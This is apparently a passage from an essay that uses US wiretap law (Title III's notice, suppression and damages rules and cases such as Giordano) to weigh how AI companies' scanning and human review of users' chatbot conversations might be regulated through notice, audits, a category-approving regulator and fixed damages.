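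The notice due within 90 days must tell the people named in the order when the judge approved the wiretap, for how long, and whether investigators intercepted anything. The judge decides whether the interest of justice calls for notifying anyone else whose communications were intercepted. California appears to be the only state that publishes how many notices go out, according to Granick and colleagues. In one series of California wiretaps in 2018, investigators captured 91,111 communications involving 1,739 people and notified 345 of them, about one in five. Judges can postpone notice, so some of the others may have heard later, but those who never heard had no way to find out whether the wiretap was lawful.

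### Which breaches have consequences

The main penalty for police is suppression, which keeps unlawful recordings and any evidence derived from them out of court. Only an "aggrieved person", meaning someone whom investigators overheard or targeted, can ask for it. In February 2026 the Sixth Circuit refused to suppress evidence from an improper Arizona wiretap because the defendant was not an aggrieved person, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *United States v. Liggins* (2026).

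In 1974, the Supreme Court decided which breaches of wiretap law are serious enough to require suppressing the evidence. Under Title III, only the Attorney General or an assistant attorney general he had specially designated could approve a federal wiretap application. In two drug investigations, the Justice Department told judges that Assistant Attorney General Will Wilson had approved the applications. Wilson had reviewed neither, and other people had signed his name.

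In *United States v. Giordano*, the Attorney General's executive assistant approved a wiretap request while the Attorney General was traveling, confident that his boss would have agreed. The Supreme Court excluded the evidence because Congress had wanted a senior official who answered to the public to approve each wiretap. The professor who drafted the bill had accepted that the police would lose some cases as a result. In *United States v. Chavez*, the Attorney General had approved one of the wiretaps himself, but the form named the wrong official. The Supreme Court let prosecutors use the evidence from that wiretap because the error had not affected the decision.

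*Giordano* requires courts to suppress evidence when the government breaks a rule that "directly and substantially" serves Congress's aim of limiting wiretaps. The test is sensible, but it lets judges excuse many violations. In *United States v. Brunson* (2020), the Fourth Circuit upheld orders that identified the approving officials without naming them. In *Dahda v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld orders containing language that authorized interception outside the judge's territory, because it regarded that language as surplus.

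Courts also disagree about whether prosecutors can use evidence from a defective wiretap order if officers reasonably relied on the order. The Supreme Court allowed this for search warrants in 1984. The Sixth Circuit held in *Rice* that this good-faith exception does not apply to Title III, but the Eighth Circuit in *United States v. Friend* (2021) and the Fourth Circuit in *United States v. Valfonso Dewitt* (2025) took the opposite view.

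Fettig (2012), a former federal prosecutor, makes the best case for the good-faith exception in *When "Good Faith" Makes Good Sense*. He points out that a federal wiretap application gets more scrutiny than an application for an ordinary search warrant, and that excluding the results can waste months of work against a violent organization. He would excuse only reasonable reliance on the order authorizing the wiretap, not a failure to minimize. Granick and colleagues object that Congress could hardly have meant in 1968 to adopt an exception that the Court invented 16 years later. Fettig argues that Congress did not want suppression under the statute to go further than it did in search law generally, but concedes that the statute is unclear and asks Congress to amend it.

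Fettig is right that suppressing evidence because of a judge's mistake does little to deter officers. But suppression also gives the people who were overheard a remedy, and an exception for such mistakes would leave most of them without one.

Courts still suppress evidence, as in *Panousopoulos*, a June 2026 Ninth Circuit case. An FBI agent's affidavit gave the impression that an Arizona county treasurer had held back a tax delinquency notice as a favor, but the conversation took place in February, months before any notice was due. The judges agreed that the agent had been reckless, because she had summarized part of the tax law in the same affidavit.

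The largest gap is that Title III's suppression rule doesn't cover text. Congress left electronic messages out of the rule when it extended the statute to them in 1986, after discussions with the Justice Department. A defendant can ask a court to exclude an illegally intercepted phone call because the police broke the statute, but to exclude an illegally intercepted email, he has to show that they violated the Constitution. Most chatbot conversations are typed, so a law that copied Title III word for word would have the same gap.

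Spoken conversations have more protection, even when a private person makes the recording. Ashley Grayson challenged the use of a recorded FaceTime call in which she offered to pay for a murder. The Sixth Circuit had allowed it under a "clean-hands" exception. The Tennessee Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (2026) urged the Supreme Court to reject that exception, arguing that technology was making unlawful interceptions more common. The government then conceded that the exception does not exist, and in June the Court sent the case back in *Ashley Grayson v. United States* (2026). Justice Alito dissented, arguing that other evidence plainly proved her guilt. If courts accept the concession, prosecutors could not use at trial a spoken chat that an AI company had unlawfully intercepted.

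### Damages and prison

Illegal interception can bring up to five years in prison, and victims can sue. Under section 2520 of the U.S. Code, a court can usually award the victim's losses plus the violator's profits, or a fixed sum if that is higher. The fixed sum is the greater of $10,000 or $100 for each day of the violation. In 1968 the minimum was $1,000, according to the amendment history in the U.S. Code.

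The police rarely face these penalties. In 2001 Congress excluded the United States from suits under section 2520, though a separate law allows some claims against it. An officer who relied on a court order in good faith has a complete defense. Granick and colleagues found that victims seldom sue government officials, and that prosecutors seem to charge officials only for blatant abuse such as forging wiretap orders.

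An AI company is a private business and has no court order to rely on, so damages could be much more effective against it than they have been against the police.

### Did Title III restrain wiretapping?

Granick and colleagues argue that Title III made wiretapping routine. Judges approved 304 wiretaps in 1969 and 3,813 in 2017. The 2017 wiretaps that investigators installed overheard an average of 149 people each, or about 360,000 in all, counting people once for each tap that caught them. Meanwhile, courts relaxed the necessity and minimization duties, and the remedies weakened. Dempsey's *Communications Privacy in the Digital Age* described this erosion in 1997.

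They conclude that lawmakers should regulate new tools such as face surveillance under stricter versions of Title III's rules, including objective criteria for necessity, prompt deletion of innocent people's data and a suppression rule that expressly has no good-faith exception. They also think that no regulation may be adequate for some kinds of surveillance.

The National Wiretap Commission, which Congress created to review the statute, judged it much more favorably in 1976. President Carter endorsed the Commission's main findings in *Wiretapping and Electronic Surveillance Message to the Congress* (1979). The Commission had found no case in which officers sought a wiretap order for an apparently corrupt purpose. It also credited Title III with reducing illegal taps by restricting the sale of wiretapping devices and punishing people who used them.

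Both assessments can be right, because they cover different periods. The Commission examined the first eight years, before the good-faith exception existed and before Congress extended the law to text without adding a suppression rule for it. Its verdict is therefore little evidence of how the safeguards would hold up later. Granick and colleagues have no reliable baseline for measuring growth. Federal agents ran 322 wiretaps in 1954, but nobody knows how many the local police ran, often with a telephone company's secret help. Reported wiretaps have also dropped by more than half since 2017.

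Title III improved on a system in which officials set most of their own limits. Its critics' warning that it would legitimize surveillance carries most weight when a ban is a serious possibility, as it was in 1967. AI companies already scan conversations, mostly lawfully, so their position is closer to that of the Justice Department in the 1940s. Regulation would not give them a new power, but it could make scanning look settled and reduce the pressure to develop more private designs.

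### Notice and appeal

AI scanning involves no judge and usually no trial. Suppressing evidence deters police because they want convictions, but a company that mainly wants to close an account loses little if a court excludes the chat. Lawmakers would need other ways to enforce the rules.

Users could enforce the rules themselves if they knew what companies had done with their chats. The nearest existing example is the appeals process that companies run for banned users, but it helps only people who have lost access. If a reviewer reads a novelist's chats and clears them, the novelist has nothing to appeal and probably doesn't know that anyone read them.

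Following Title III's notice rule, the company could tell each affected user within 90 days that a person had opened a conversation, and why. In the invented example of a billion conversations, that would mean about 10,800 notices, a trivial number for a company that size. In 1979, Carter made the related suggestion that Congress study whether businesses that monitor customers should have to notify them, so that customers' implied consent would rest on some public understanding of the monitoring.

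Notice would sometimes warn a criminal, so companies would need permission to delay it. The California figures suggest that delay and discretion can easily leave most people uninformed. Granick and colleagues propose a good safeguard for wiretaps: requiring a written reason for each delay and publishing how many people did and did not receive notice.

The company would still judge its own mistakes. The EU's Digital Services Act partly addresses this problem by letting users of online platforms take disputes to certified outside bodies. But those bodies cannot impose binding decisions, and the Act fits chatbots poorly.

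### Outside auditors

An auditor could review a random sample of the conversations that employees had opened, with names masked, and judge whether the flags were reasonable and whether the reviewers had read more than they needed to. No single user can see enough to check this. The audit would intrude little further on users' privacy, because someone has already read those conversations. The auditor could also send the monitoring software test messages to find out what it misses.

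The Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to undergo an independent audit every year, but the platforms choose and pay the auditors. Facebook's experience in the United States shows how an audit can fail. A 2012 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, required Facebook to get an outside assessment of its privacy program every two years. The accounting firm PwC found the program's controls effective for the two years to February 2017, although Facebook had learned during that period that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained users' data without their permission.

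The auditor must therefore choose the sample, and the company must not be able to edit the records. Title III's seal protects wiretap recordings from such editing. For some business customers, Anthropic keeps an access log that its reviewers cannot alter. This log could do the same for chats if an outsider held a copy.

### A regulator that approves categories

A regulator could approve each category of scanning in advance, as a judge approves each wiretap. It could also ask for progress reports and withdraw approval if a category produced almost nothing but false alarms. *Giordano* suggests another useful requirement, that one named executive sign each application so that a company could not later blame a committee. Similarly, Carter opposed letting local federal prosecutors approve wiretap applications because he wanted responsibility to lead to an identifiable person.

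The closest American example is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added in 2008, it has reviewed categories of foreign surveillance and the procedures for handling the results, without approving individual targets. Its weakness has been that it depends on what the government tells it. A court opinion released in 2023 showed that the FBI had misused its searches of the collected messages more than 278,000 times.

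A regulator of AI companies would depend on the companies in the same way, so it would need auditors. It would also need to act quickly, because new kinds of misuse appear faster than agencies usually work. Under a rule like Title III's emergency provision, a company could start scanning for a new danger immediately and apply for approval within a fixed period.

### Suits over broken promises

The FTC can already act against a company that deceives its customers, and it fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for violating an earlier settlement. State attorneys general have similar powers. In 2021 the FTC also used a remedy similar to wiretap law's suppression rule when it made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete face recognition models built from the photos of users it had allegedly misled. A company that trained a classifier on chats it had promised not to use could face the same order.

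But these suits mostly hold a company to what it has told its users. A provider that clearly states that it scans everything and keeps flagged chats for years has deceived nobody. Consumer protection law can punish a company for falsely claiming limits on scanning or keeping chats, but it is much less likely to impose limits the company never promised.

### Fixed damages

If the law set fixed damages for each violation, users could sue without proving a financial loss, and enforcement would not depend on an agency's budget. One model is Title III, which provides for $10,000, and California's $5,000 damages have led to many lawsuits over website chatbots.

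Damages in those suits can also be far out of proportion to the harm. If a design error led the invented company to break the rules for all 10,000 innocent conversations that its reviewers opened, damages of $10,000 each would come to $100 million. Some companies would respond to that risk by reviewing fewer cases and letting software close accounts without a human check. Lawmakers could avoid this by capping damages and tying them to specific failures, such as keeping a chat past its deadline or opening one without recording a reason.

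A company that has to pay when its chatbot harms someone has a reason to monitor its users more closely, unless it also has to pay for monitoring them improperly. The privacy group EPIC supports A5607, a New Jersey bill on chatbot liability, and argued that major chatbot companies will not voluntarily put safety ahead of profit. *New Jersey Wants "Accountable" Chatbots, But At What Privacy Cost?* (2026), the article that EPIC linked to, asks how the bill would affect privacy.

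Federal courts might dismiss many users' lawsuits. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible terrorists. The Supreme Court held that people whose files were never sent to anyone had suffered no concrete harm and could not sue for damages in federal court. An AI company could easily keep a false label on a user for years without sharing it. State courts can apply looser rules about who may sue, so a state law might protect users better than a federal one.

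Congress would also have to rewrite the good-faith defense, which covers reliance on "a statutory authorization". Otherwise, a company could argue that a regulator's approval of a category excused whatever it did afterwards.

### Would regulation make companies agents of the state?

The companies could object that state rules would turn their scanning into a government search, as federal rules did with the railways' drug tests in *Skinner*.

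Notice requirements, audits and damages for careless handling create little of this risk, because they only limit what companies do with chats. A regulator that approves scanning creates more, since a defendant could argue that it endorsed the search that caught him. The risk would be smaller if the regulator could refuse or restrict categories of scanning but not request them, and if it received no information about individual users. The company would also have to remain free to stop scanning, and auditors would have to be barred from passing chats to the police.

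If a court accepted the argument, users would gain Fourth Amendment rights against the company, and prosecutors would have to defend the evidence. A company that wants minimal regulation has a reason to make the argument, but it is strongest against laws that require scanning, which would also be the worst laws for users' privacy.
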